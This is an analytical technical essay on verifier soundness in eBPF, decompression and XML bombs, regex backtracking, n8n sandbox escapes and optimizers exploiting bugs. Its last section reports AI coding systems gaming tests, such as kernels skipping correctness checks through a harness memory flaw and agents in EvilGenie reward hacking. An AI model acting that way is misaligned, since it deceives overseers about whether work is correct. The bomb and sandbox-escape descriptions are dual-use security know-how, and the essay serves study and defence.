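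The proof for kernel version 5.19 depended on a clean-up step at the end of every rule. The rules for AND, OR and XOR were wrong for some sets of inputs, but this step prevented those sets from ever arising. As developers made the step more complicated, the proofs became harder. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier of the Linux Kernel* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan et al., 2024) reports that checking took a few hours for early versions and 36 hours for 5.19. From version 6.4 on, the solver ran for weeks without finishing.

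They proved each rule and the shared step separately. This worked only if every rule was sound by itself, so they corrected the six that were not (three operations, each in 64-bit and 32-bit form), and kernel developers accepted the changes. In a conference talk, Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2024) said that most checks now took minutes and that they ran Agni regularly on new kernel versions. By 2026 the proofs covered a test release of version 7.1.

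Agni covers only value tracking, which is about 2,100 lines of code in kernel version 5.19. Its soundness condition also doesn't cover sets that contain no real values, so Agni missed the contradictions on impossible paths. Proving every rule in this part would not rule out mistakes in pointer tracking or in the shortcut for skipping paths.

### Making the verifier check itself

Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, describe a way to test the whole verifier without specifying how it should work. They generate a program that the verifier accepts, run it, and record the actual values in its registers. They then modify the program to perform a forbidden operation if a register holds its recorded value. A correct verifier must reject the modified program, because that value can occur. If the verifier accepts it, the set of values it computed as possible for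 that register must have left out a real one.

A few arithmetic operations combine several registers into one number, so a single test covers them all. In one case, the verifier recorded a stored −1 as 4,294,967,295 because of a wrong type conversion. The original program did nothing harmful, so a tool that looked only for crashes would have missed the error.

In a month of testing, Sun and Su found 15 previously unknown bugs in the eBPF verifier, which has about 20,000 lines of code. Twelve could make the verifier accept unsafe programs, and three made it reject safe ones. Two of the bugs allowed a user with limited permissions to take full control of the system. Six were in the range analysis, part of which earlier work had formally verified. Sun and Su explain that formal verification can miss bugs because the specification can be incomplete or differ from the code. Their method can't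 show that no bugs remain, since it tests only the programs it generates.

In 2025, Chaignon proposed adding a similar check to the kernel as a testing option. It would compare real values with the verifier's records while programs run. Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues, in *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*, instead compare the verifier's decisions with a written specification, which can also reveal programs that the verifier wrongly rejects.

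### Letting the user supply a proof

The repairs so far make the verifier's answers more reliable, but don't help much with safe programs that ranges and known bits can't describe. Sun (2025) proposed the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) for this problem in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When the verifier can't show that a program is safe, it sends a logical condition to software outside the kernel. That software finds a proof, and the kernel only checks it. Java's type maps divide the work similarly.

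In Sun's example, a program takes a random 32-bit number and copies its sign bit into every position, which gives 0 or −1. It then applies AND with −134, which gives 0 or −134. One later path runs only if the result is −136, which is impossible. The verifier still follows that path because it records many bits as unknown without recording that they are all copies of the same bit, and −136 fits both the bit pattern and the range it tracks. BCF keeps the exact formula instead. An outside solver proves the path impossible in 715 steps, the kernel checks them, and the verifier drops the path.

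With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. BCF's proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel could check the largest within about three seconds. The proof checker has about 5,000 lines of code, whereas solvers have more than 500,000. Its 50 proof rules are independent, so a developer can add one without affecting the others.

In a first reply that was explicitly not yet a review, Starovoitov (2025), an eBPF maintainer, asked why Sun's collection contained about 1,500 program files instead of 512, and which gaps in the verifier the programs revealed beyond three examples in the paper. Sun (2025) answered that many of the 1,588 files came from the same source code, and that 512 remained after removing duplicates. If a few kinds of imprecision cause most of the rejections, simpler changes to the verifier might fix them without a proof checker.

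BCF doesn't repair unsound rules, because the verifier never requests a proof for a position it has wrongly recorded as safe. Other designs move more of the work out of the kernel. In *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025), software outside the kernel infers the entire proof, and only the checker has to be trusted. A talk at the 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference presented another such design.

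Rex and the proof-based designs both aim to accept more safe programs, but Rex suits kernels whose owner controls the compiler and trusts the program's author. A proof checker examines the program itself, so the owner can accept code from an untrusted author, provided that the checker's rules cover everything the code can affect. That condition is hard to meet, as Spectre and the helper functions show.

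## Small files that exhaust memory or time

The eBPF program that could block a kernel for 19,000 years used nested loops, but a file can cause similar trouble in a format without loops. A few hundred bytes can describe gigabytes of output, and a correct parser will run out of memory or time trying to produce all of it. The attacker gains no access to the computer this way.

### A billion laughs

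XML is a text format for structured documents. An XML document can define entities, names that stand for pieces of text. The parser replaces each reference to an entity with its text, which may refer to other entities. XML forbids an entity from referring to itself, even indirectly, so the definitions amount to a straight-line program and the expansion always ends.

Suppose the first entity contains s bytes of text, and each of k further entities consists of b references to the one before it. If Lᵢ is the expanded length at level i, then

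L₀ = s and Lᵢ = b × Lᵢ₋₁, so Lₖ = bᵏ × s

The file contains only k × b references. Each new level adds b references to the file and multiplies the output by b. The best-known example, "billion laughs", uses the text "lol" with ten references at each of nine levels:

| Level | Copies of "lol" | Expanded size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 bytes |
| 1 | 10 | 30 bytes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 kilobytes |
| 6 | 1 million | 3 megabytes |
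| 9 | 1 billion | 3 gigabytes |

Each definition takes just under 80 characters, so the whole file is smaller than a kilobyte.

PyPI's *XML bomb protection for Python stdlib modules* describes a variant that avoids nesting, so a parser that only refuses deeply nested entities would not stop it. The file defines one long entity and refers to it many times. If half of an X-byte file is the entity's text and the other half is three-character references, the output is X/2 × X/6 = X²/12 bytes. A 200-kilobyte file then repeats 100,000 characters about 33,000 times, which gives 3.3 gigabytes.

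Limiting the number of expansions doesn't reliably stop this variant either. Java's default limit is 64,000, according to Java System Properties' *jdk.xml.entityExpansionLimit Java System Property*. That stops the billion laughs file early, but the 200-kilobyte file stays well below the limit.

### Zip files that share their contents

Most zip files use DEFLATE compression, which replaces repeated data with instructions to copy earlier output. One instruction copies at most 258 bytes and takes at least two bits, one for the length and one for the distance to look back. One byte of compressed data can therefore produce at most 4 × 258 = 1,032 bytes.

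Older "zip bombs" exceeded this limit by putting archives inside archives, since each layer can multiply the size again. The most famous, 42.zip, expands to 4.5 petabytes (4.5 million gigabytes) if a program unpacks all six layers. But most programs unpack only the first layer, which comes to 0.6 megabytes (Fifield 2019, *A better zip bomb*).

Fifield found a way to reach petabytes in a single round of decompression. A zip file ends with a central directory, which lists the files and gives the location of each one. Several entries can point to the same compressed data. Suppose 1,000 bytes of data expand to 1 megabyte. The first file takes 1,078 bytes including its headers, but each additional file adds only a 47-byte directory entry. As files are added, the ratio of unzipped to zipped size approaches 1,000,000 / 47, or about 21,000 to 1. A larger block of shared data raises it further.

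Zip stores each filename twice, once in the directory and once in a header just before the file's data, and some parsers reject this simple version because the two don't match. Fifield therefore gave every file its own header and placed all the headers in front of the shared data. DEFLATE can mark a stretch of bytes as uncompressed, so that the parser copies them unchanged. Each file uses this feature to include all the headers after its own in its contents, followed by the shared data.

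The output is largest when headers and shared data each take up about half of the zip file. Each file needs 81 bytes of overhead, and Fifield's simplified model gives a zip file of X bytes an output of about

X² × 1,032 / (4 × 81) ≈ 3.2 X²

For a file the size of 42.zip, this predicts 5.7 gigabytes. The real file also has to store filenames and reaches 5.5:

| File | Compressed size | After one round | After all rounds |
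|---|---|---|---|
| 42.zip | 42 kilobytes | 0.6 megabytes | 4.5 petabytes |
| Fifield's small example | 42 kilobytes | 5.5 gigabytes | The same |
| Fifield's large example | 10 megabytes | 281 terabytes | The same |
| Fifield's example with 64-bit extensions | 46 megabytes | 4.5 petabytes | The same |

The construction works because most parsers read the central directory first and jump to each entry, so they don't detect that the entries overlap. A parser that reads the zip file from front to back will probably extract only the first file. Generating a parser from a formal grammar doesn't necessarily prevent the attack. The Nail project's example zip parser was generated this way, and it unpacks Fifield's small and large examples, as most parsers do.

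### When the scanner is the victim

This particular bomb is easy to detect. Adler's *Detect and reject a zip bomb using overlapped entries* (2019) changed UnZip to keep a list of the parts of the file it has already covered and reject any overlap. But according to AusCERT's *[SECURITY] [DLA 1846-1] unzip security update* (2019), the first version Debian released interfered with building the Firefox browser, because it rejected an included zip-like file that was harmless but had its directory at the start instead of the end. Debian corrected the check three weeks later.

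Fifield warns that the check has to be part of the parser. The zip format has no single well-defined method for finding the central directory, so a separate filter and the program that unpacks the file may read different lists of files. Adding up the sizes in the headers doesn't work either, because they can be false.

A scanner that unpacks files to inspect them is vulnerable to the same attack. Böck (2019, *clamav*) reported that Fifield's examples caused extremely long scans in the antivirus program ClamAV. When ClamAV ran as a background service, interrupting the scan didn't stop the load on the processor.

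### The pattern that took down Cloudflare

For regular expressions in their original form, a finite-state machine can check a text in a single pass. Many programs backtrack instead. They try one way of matching the text, and if it fails, they go back to the last choice and try another.

On July 2, 2019, a regular expression disrupted websites around the world for 27 minutes. The expression was part of a new firewall rule at Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, explains that the critical part of the pattern matched any characters, then any characters, then an equals sign, then any characters.

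Suppose a text has n characters and no equals sign. The first two parts of the pattern can take up the text in many different ways, and after each one the program looks for an equals sign. From the first character, there are (n + 1)(n + 2) / 2 ways. The program then starts again from the second character, the third and so on, for a total of

(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) / 6

attempts. For 20 characters this comes to 1,771 attempts, and Graham-Cumming counted 4,067 steps, since an attempt can take several. A text of 1,000 characters would need about 168 million attempts. Some patterns are far worse. If a pattern repeats a group that itself contains a repetition, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide n letters into groups, or over 500 million for 30 letters.

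A Cloudflare engineer wrote the rule to detect malicious scripts, and no attack was involved. The rule was running in a trial mode that couldn't block anything. Cloudflare's tests checked which requests a rule would catch, but not how much processor time it used. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against excessive processor use while trying to make the firewall more efficient.

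Ken Thompson published a solution in 1968, an algorithm that follows all possible matches at once. It reads each character only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the text. Cloudflare decided to switch to a regular expression engine that guarantees this. Such engines typically leave out some popular extensions, such as requiring a later part of the text to repeat an earlier one, so they reject some patterns that people already use.

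### Guaranteed to finish, but not soon

A total language rules out infinite loops, but its programs can still take far too long to run. *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* (matklad, 2024) shows how little the guarantee excludes. If a program's running time stays below a primitive recursive function of its input, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, it can be rewritten in a language where the number of passes through each loop is fixed before the loop starts. The new program repeats one step of a Turing machine as many times as the bound allows. For n = 9, the bound is already far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such a language can therefore express nearly every practical algorithm, along with many programs that would never finish in practice.

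The Ackermann function grows faster still. In matklad's version, it starts with adding 1, and each new level repeats the level before:

A₁(x) = x + 1

A_{d+1}(x) = the result of applying A_d to x, x + 2 times in a row

| Level | Value for x = 1 | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 2 | 4 | Adding 1 three times gives 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 22 | Applying level 2 three times gives 4, 10, 22 |
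| 4 | A number with about 121 million digits | Applying level 3 three times gives 22, then 402,653,182, then this number |

If the level rises with x, the function eventually outgrows every function that can be computed using only numbers and loops of fixed length. Its computation still always finishes, because each level applies the level below only a finite number of times.

Dhall, a total language for configuration files, can express the Ackermann function in a few lines, as GitHub's *Ackermann function in Dhall* shows. Dhall's loops have a fixed number of passes, but they can build functions as well as numbers. The program starts with the function "add 1" and repeatedly replaces it with a function that applies the previous one many times.

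Dhall's creator promised in the language's 2016 launch post on the blog Haskell for All that evaluation always halts, but added that it could take longer than the age of the universe. A later post on the blog, *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (2020), concedes that the absence of Turing completeness provides few safety guarantees by itself. It argues that the benefit is indirect, because to make a language total, designers have to remove general recursion, forbid arbitrary side effects and build a type system without loopholes, and these are useful in their own right.

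People who run untrusted Dhall code still limit how long it can run. Gonzalez (2020) said in the talk *Dhall* that Dhall files never hang, but the talk's example of a secure server stops every request after seven seconds. The Ruby version of Dhall also has a time limit, which users can change (RubyDoc's *Dhall for Ruby*). Gonzalez considers Dhall's greatest safeguard to be that its programs can't do anything to the computer except import other Dhall code, but this doesn't limit how much they compute.

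### Limits on output

The main defenses restrict different quantities:

| Defense | What it limits | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification limit | Output relative to input | During expansion |
| Output cap | Total output | During expansion |
| Step budget | Operations performed | While the program runs |
| Static cost estimate | Operations in the worst case | Before the program runs |

The XML parser Expat added an amplification limit in 2021. Pipping (2021), in *CVE-2013-0340 "Billion Laughs" fixed in Expat 2.4.0*, credits the idea to Nick Wellnhofer, who suggested stopping when the output exceeds the input by a certain factor. By default, the factor is 100 and Expat enforces it only after 8 megabytes of output. The limit also stops the variant without nesting, because it applies however the document produces its output. Because the limit is a ratio, a 10-megabyte document can still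 expand to a gigabyte.

Some legitimate documents also expand a lot. DITA, a format for technical manuals, uses entities heavily. GNOME's *Better protection against amplification attacks related to XML entities*, a proposal for the parser libxml2, therefore combines its amplification limit with an allowance of a few megabytes for any document. Even so, a user reported in Python's *XMLSyntaxError* that libxml2 refused to load large DITA files because they exceeded the maximum amplification.

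An amplification limit also depends on correct counting. Pipping (2024) fixed a case in *lib/xmlparse.c* where Expat counted an entire document as indirect input, which left 0 bytes of direct input and made the ratio impossible to calculate. Another flaw, CVE-2025-59375, became public in September 2025. A document of about 250 kilobytes could make Expat reserve about 800 megabytes of memory without producing a similar amount of output. Expat 2.7.2 added a separate limit on memory.

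An output cap sets an absolute maximum, but it has to cover every place where a program expands data. CVE-2026-21441, from January 2026, affected urllib3, a Python library for downloading web content. Programs could read a compressed response in small pieces to limit how much they unpacked. But if the response was a redirect, urllib3 unpacked all of it before the program asked for any data. A cap also rejects every legitimate file above the maximum, even if the file expands slowly.

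Fifield recommends running the parser in a sandbox that limits its time, memory and disk space. These limits work even against bombs that nobody has invented yet, but they can also stop a legitimate large job. In a note added to the online version of *A better zip bomb* in July 2019, Fifield disputed that UnZip's ability to unpack a zip bomb of this kind was a vulnerability or even a bug, since UnZip followed the specification.

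### Step budgets and cost estimates

A step budget limits running time even for a Turing-complete language. The interpreter subtracts from a counter at each basic operation and stops the program when the counter reaches zero. This budget is called fuel in some WebAssembly engines and gas in the Ethereum blockchain.

A limit on operations has to weight each operation by the resources it uses. A program that doubles a one-character string 30 times performs only 30 operations but produces over a billion characters, much like the billion laughs file. The scripting language Rhai therefore treats memory as a separate resource to limit (Rhai's *Safety and Protection Against DOS Attacks*).

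A system can avoid starting a program that would take too long by first estimating its running time from its code. Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, does this for rules that check whether a configuration object is valid. Users write these rules in CEL, a small language that is deliberately not Turing-complete. According to Kubernetes (2022), this makes it possible to compute a worst-case running time for any CEL expression in advance, and Kubernetes rejects rules whose estimate is too high.

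The estimate depends on how large the data can be. A rule that compares every item in a list of n items with every other needs about n² comparisons. If the author declares a maximum of 100 items, that is 10,000 comparisons. Without a declared maximum, the estimator uses a very long list and may reject a rule that would only run on five items. Speed (2024) gave a conference talk on relatively simple rules that Kubernetes rejected with estimates over 100 times the limit.

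Declaring a maximum size usually solves the problem, but the estimator has to take that limit into account. Red Hat describes a bug in which the estimator ignored the declared maximum length of fields that can hold either a number or text, and so overestimated how much computation legitimate rules needed. The eBPF verifier has a similar problem when it rejects safe programs because its ranges are too imprecise.

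Kubernetes also counts the work a rule actually does as it runs. Kubernetes' *package cel* limits one evaluation to 1 million units, or roughly a tenth of a second, and all the rules for an object to a combined 10 million. Developers note on GitHub that these units don't directly measure processor time.

A program with a budget can still use up resources until it reaches the limit. In another GitHub discussion, a developer considered a policy that makes 29 authorization checks at 350,000 units each. The first 28 fit within the budget, so Kubernetes would run them and then abort the policy at the last one. When the developer tested this, even 29 checks didn't reach the limit, apparently because Kubernetes miscalculated the units they used.

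The system also needs a rule for what happens after it aborts a check. In Kubernetes, administrators set this rule with failurePolicy. If they choose "Ignore", Kubernetes accepts the object without the check, so someone who can make a check exceed its budget can bypass it.

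## Workflow expressions that are evaluated twice

Kubernetes can estimate how much computation a CEL rule will need because CEL is a small language. n8n, a tool for automating business tasks, also lets users write short expressions, but in JavaScript, which is Turing-complete. A user connects steps into a workflow, such as sending an email whenever someone fills in a form, and writes expressions for details like the recipient's address. n8n restricts what these expressions can access rather than what they can compute. An expression may use the workflow's data but nothing else on the server.

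An escape is serious because n8n stores the passwords and access keys for the services its workflows use. Cohen and Fogel (2026) point out in *Weird Machine Compositors* that the process that evaluated expressions could also read the key that decrypts those credentials. They found several escapes, and both work for Pillar Security, a security vendor with a commercial interest in alarming results. However, n8n's advisories confirm the flaws they reported, and other researchers found similar ones.

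### How n8n tried to contain JavaScript

n8n's original engine processes an expression in four stages. It first parses the text into a syntax tree. For example, price + tax becomes a node for the addition, with the names price and tax below it. A rewriter then replaces each name with a lookup in the workflow's data, so tax becomes "the entry called tax in this workflow". If an expression contains the name of a sensitive object on the server, the lookup searches only the workflow's data and never reaches the real object. Next, n8n compiles the rewritten tree into a JavaScript function. Finally, runtime checks block certain operations while the function runs.

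The rewriter decided how to treat a name by the type of its parent node in the syntax tree. Cohen and Fogel counted instructions for 25 node types, but ESTree, a standard format for JavaScript syntax trees, defines 72. The rewriter left names under the types without instructions unchanged, so they referred to the real objects on the server.

n8n's programmers had a safeguard against forgotten cases. They wrote the rewriter in TypeScript, whose compiler can check that a program covers every possibility. But the type definitions they relied on left spread syntax, which copies the contents of one list or object into another, out of the relevant groups. The compiler therefore reported no missing case. When a name did turn up inside a spread, the code for supposedly impossible cases let it through instead of stopping.

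The danger is smaller than the gap of 47 types suggests. A number node, for instance, can't contain a name. Cohen and Fogel rate 31 of the 47 as low risk, and spread syntax is the only one they confirmed as exploitable.

### Seven months of reports and patches

The first flaw in the series became public on December 19, 2025 (GCVE, 2025). Cohen and Fogel reported the next ones. *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* (Nehorai, 2026) describes two more reported by the security company JFrog, and The Hacker News (2026) covers a later one reported by another firm, Security Joes.

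| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cohen and Fogel report an escape |
| December 23 | n8n releases a patch |
| December 24 | Cohen and Fogel report an escape that the patch doesn't stop |
| January 2026 | n8n releases version 2.4.0 with nine security fixes |
| January 27 | JFrog publishes two more escapes, one of them through expressions |
| February 4 | n8n publishes its advisory on the December reports |
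| February 7 | Cohen and Fogel report the spread escape and a separate flaw in forms |
| February 25 | n8n patches both |
| July 15 | Security Joes reports an escape through arrow functions, a short way to write functions |
| July 22 | n8n patches it |

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) recorded the patches of February 4, and its *n8n security advisory (AV26-176)* recorded those of February 25. According to n8n's *Security Advisory*, the first fixed version in the 2.4 series was 2.4.5, so the nine fixes in 2.4.0 hadn't fully dealt with the December reports.

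Cohen and Fogel emphasize that the spread escape happened in the rewriting stage, before any of the nine fixes, all runtime checks, could run. But their own breakdown shows that several of the checks would have missed the escape anyway, because they blocked other names and properties. n8n's February patch made the rewriter handle spread syntax and banned several dangerous names.

Security Joes found the July escape while testing that patch. By then the rewriter had an entry for arrow functions, but the entry specified no action. The Hacker News confirmed this by comparing the source code before and after the fix, although it couldn't confirm the whole attack. Cohen and Fogel propose measuring a sandbox by the share of constructs it handles, but that share can include constructs the sandbox handles incorrectly.

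The July attack relied on a second gap. n8n checked the property names written in an expression, but a JavaScript expression can also compute a property's name while it runs and pass it to a function as data. By Rice's theorem, no checker can determine for every JavaScript expression which names it will compute, so n8n also needs checks at runtime. These can fail too, and NVD's *CVE-2026-65591* describes an escape through the runtime check on computed names.

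### A name that spells out a sum

The flaw in forms didn't depend on a gap in the rewriter. Suppose a website evaluates anything in curly brackets, and the author of a form has written "Thank you, {name}!" The site evaluates this text twice:

| | Visitor enters Ana | Visitor enters {2 + 3} |
|---|---|---|
| Author's text | Thank you, {name}! | Thank you, {name}! |
| After the first pass | Thank you, Ana! | Thank you, {2 + 3}! |
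| After the second pass | Thank you, Ana! | Thank you, 5! |

The first pass correctly inserts the visitor's text without evaluating it, and the second correctly evaluates any expressions in the text it receives. Together they let a visitor run an expression, which only the author should be able to do. A name without brackets gives the same result after two passes as after one, so tests with ordinary names would never reveal the problem.

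n8n's forms had this flaw. They are public, so a visitor needs no account. n8n inserted the visitor's text into a later page of the form, then searched the result for expressions and evaluated those as well. This could expose data from the workflow. Combined with a sandbox escape, it let a stranger run commands on the server.

The number of servers at risk is disputed. Cohen (2026), in *Zero Click Unauthenticated RCE in n8n*, wrote that the flaw affected every server with a multi-step form that displays a visitor's input, and reported over 50,000 potentially vulnerable forms. According to n8n's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-75g8-rv7v-32f7* (2026), a form is vulnerable only if its creator also put an equals sign at the start of the field that displays the input. n8n saw no practical reason to do this and expected creators to notice the mistake, so it rated the flaw "High" instead of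 "Critical", although the standard scoring formula gave 9.5 out of 10. Cohen's count comes from a scan for public forms, which doesn't establish how many were set up this way.

n8n fixed the flaw by removing the second pass. The first had already evaluated every expression the author intended, and Cohen and Fogel report that the forms kept all their features.

### Why approving each part isn't enough

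The double evaluation is a case of COMPOSITION. Separate checks of the author's text and the visitor's text could both rightly pass, because the first contains one harmless expression and the second is a string that nothing was supposed to run. Catching the problem also requires knowing which program will read the output and whether that program will treat it as data or as code.

Checking the combined text before the second pass wouldn't be enough, because the first pass doesn't record which parts came from the visitor. Cohen and Fogel call this loss of origin "trust laundering". In their example, a visitor's message goes from a form through three steps, which add information, format a reply, and send the reply with the company's stored credentials. Each step treats its input as ordinary workflow data, and none checks whether the visitor should be trusted.

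Expressions can also affect each other without passing any text along. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes a flaw from September 2026 that let an expression replace a built-in function n8n's original engine used to generate code. Code that the engine generated later could then contain the attacker's instructions, so even a checker that correctly analyzed the text of every later expression could be wrong about the code that ran.

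An outside loop can also make a loop-free format Turing complete by feeding its output back in as input. In n8n, two passes were enough because JavaScript already supplied the computing power and the visitor lacked only permission to use it.

Users can still build a second pass with a helper that evaluates a string as an expression. According to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*, version 3.0 removes this helper from steps that run custom code, but it continues to work inside expressions. Removing the second pass from forms therefore doesn't protect a workflow that applies the helper to a visitor's text.

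### Listing what is forbidden or what is allowed

Cohen and Fogel conclude that a sandbox that blocks a list of dangerous constructs can't be fixed. JavaScript keeps gaining features, and a blocklist lets through anything its developers didn't anticipate. They cite two other sandboxes with similar histories. The developers of vm2, a popular sandbox for server-side JavaScript, deprecated it in 2023 after repeated escapes. It was later revived, and another escape followed in 2026. Jinja2, a template language for Python, has a sandbox that blocks certain attributes. In December 2024 its developers patched an indirect route to a string-formatting method, and a flaw published in March 2025 let templates bypass the sandbox through a filter that looks up attributes.

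These histories show that blocklists are hard to complete, but they don't prove that completing one is impossible. Cohen and Fogel chose sandboxes that had failed and didn't compare them with any that hadn't. They also cite Java's Security Manager, although OpenJDK gave low use and the amount of maintenance work as reasons for dropping it. The growth of JavaScript doesn't explain the escapes through spread syntax and arrow functions either. Arrow functions joined the standard in 2015 and spread syntax for objects in 2018, but n8n first appeared in 2019, so the rewriter's list was incomplete from the start.

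Gaps like these used to be somewhat protected because finding them took a lot of work. Cohen and Fogel found the spread escape by having a language model write test expressions for constructs missing from the rewriter. They estimate that testing all 47 constructs this way would take hours instead of months. But they say they haven't individually tested the other 46, so the estimate doesn't come from a completed search.

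The rewriter's more basic flaw was that it let unknown constructs through. Rejecting them would have blocked the spread escape and any escape that relied on a future addition to JavaScript. Cohen and Fogel recommend an allowlist that permits only the constructs workflows need. Bytecode verifiers follow the same principle. An allowlist can, however, break existing workflows that use unusual constructs.

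An allowlist also has to handle every permitted construct correctly. Arrow functions are so common in JavaScript that a practical allowlist would probably include them, so the July mistake could still have happened. Cohen and Fogel concede that attackers may find a dangerous combination of permitted constructs. One of their own examples of an allowlist, the expression library expr-eval, counts against allowlists as a complete solution, because it had a security flaw in 2025 that spread to AI applications built on it.

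For this reason they consider isolation the minimum, which means running expressions where no syntax can reach the server's secrets. n8n has since made an isolated engine the default on the server, starting with version 2.35 (n8n, *Expression engine*), which is dated August 18, 2026 (n8n, *Changelog*). The new engine runs expressions in a V8 isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own memory, and by default stops any expression that takes more than five seconds or needs more than 128 megabytes. The September flaw didn't affect it. The editor in the user's browser still uses the original engine by default.

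Isolation depends on the boundary between the isolated code and the rest of the system. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) describes a flaw in n8n's isolated engine that let an expression alter a built-in object from the main process. The reported result was a denial of service, which is less serious than running commands on the server. Zapier, another automation service, ran users' code in isolated cloud environments, but at first all users in an account shared one environment. Cohen and Fogel report that an attack exploited this sharing and that Zapier fixed the problem by giving each user a separate environment.

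n8n now also offers an allowlist that doesn't reject anything. If administrators turn it on, the server directly evaluates expressions that use only a fixed set of operations, such as reading a field or comparing two values, and sends all others to the configured engine. An expression outside the list still works, so the allowlist doesn't break existing workflows.

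## Whether optimizers and AI models find unintended interpreter behavior

A language model helped Cohen and Fogel escape from n8n's sandbox, but they already knew where to look. It is less clear whether an optimizer or model would find unintended behavior unprompted while pursuing another goal, such as a high test score. Both possibilities matter to anyone who checks a model's output and then runs it.

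### A circuit that used more than its wires

Unprompted discoveries of unintended behavior are older than language models. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose memory determines what each logic cell computes and how the cells connect. A genetic algorithm chose the 1,800 bits that configure a ten-by-ten-cell corner of the chip. Such an algorithm tests many candidates and builds the next generation from random variations of the best ones.

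The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1-kilohertz signal and another for a 10-kilohertz signal. This was hard because the chip had no clock, and its cells reacted roughly 100,000 times faster than the signals repeated. Each candidate ran on the real chip for five seconds, and its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two signals. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit performed the task perfectly.

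To learn how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values and kept each change that didn't hurt performance. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had meant its cells to interact only through their connections, but the search rewarded anything that changed the voltage.

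The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but not when Thompson heated or cooled the chip further. In another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

The search's success depended on how circuits were scored. In earlier experiments, Thompson had recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and the search failed because small improvements didn't raise the score. Without a correction, the finer score gave circuits that merely copied the input to the output extra points because of a slight measurement error, and the search got stuck on them.

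### Bugs that raised the score

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 stories of evolved programs, robots and designs that surprised their makers. In several, the surprise came from the software that ran or scored the candidates:

| Objective | What the search found | How researchers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a program so that its output matches reference files | One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score | Many perfect scores appeared suddenly, but the programs were still visibly broken |
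| Brake a landing aircraft gently | Enormous forces overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and counted as 0 | Nearly perfect solutions appeared much too early |
| Win at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | A move to a very distant square made opposing programs run out of memory | The player won many games right after such a move |
| Forward the right input signal, using logical rules | The rules relied on the order in which the engine evaluated them | The solution had too few rules to work, yet passed every possible test |

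The aircraft simulator and the image decoder in FORCEDENTRY failed because of the same kind of arithmetic error. Like a zip bomb, the distant move is a tiny input that makes another program reserve a huge amount of memory.

In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper, so the arm should only have been able to push a small box. The search found movements that forced the gripper open by striking it against the box, which let the arm hold the box again. This comes close to recovering an ability that a restriction was meant to remove.

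Lehman and colleagues selected these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen. It also simplifies some details. For example, it describes Thompson's circuit as working only in the lab's specific temperature conditions, without mentioning the 10-degree range.

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes training a neural network to score as many points as possible in the Atari game Q\*bert. The algorithm made random changes to the network's 1.7 million numbers, tried 798 variants at a time, and combined the best. One network completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million. The previous record was around 24,000.

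Chrabaszcz and colleagues discovered the bug by watching the network play, but couldn't explain what caused it. The network didn't trigger the bug reliably. In 22 of 30 test games with slightly different starts, the same network got a low score.

### GPU code that passed without computing

Language models have found similar shortcuts. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs for graphics processors (GPUs). Sakana reported that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined the kernels and found that some of the results were bogus. In a statement included in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company explained that the system had found a memory exploit in the test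 program, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana apologized and made its tests more robust.

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel can pass such a test without doing anything. The test program first runs a reference version, which writes the correct answer to memory. It then runs the generated kernel and reads the answer from the same place. If the kernel writes nothing, the reference version's answer is still there, so the kernel passes and appears extremely fast. In other cases, the generated code did its work in one GPU queue while the test program timed another.

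The lab reports that new exploits appear after each fix and are often harder to detect. It suggests comparing measured run times with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion of the relevant operations per second, so the multiplication must take at least 0.138 milliseconds. A shorter measured time means something is wrong, even if nobody has found the exploit yet.

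A kernel that does nothing could result from an ordinary mistake, such as forgetting to save the answer. A search that rewards speed would then keep the mistake, even if the model did not understand the fault in the test. Other evidence points to more deliberate behavior. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, records explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, meaning that the agents raised their scores at the expense of the designer's intent. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies the problem across thousands of runs with three leading models, using held-back tasks to check whether higher scores reflect better code.

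In these cases the test program acted as a checker, and its faults were QUIRKs. But the programs were written in general-purpose languages, so there was no missing computing power to recover, and the shortcuts mostly replaced computation.

### From "hello" to a JPEG

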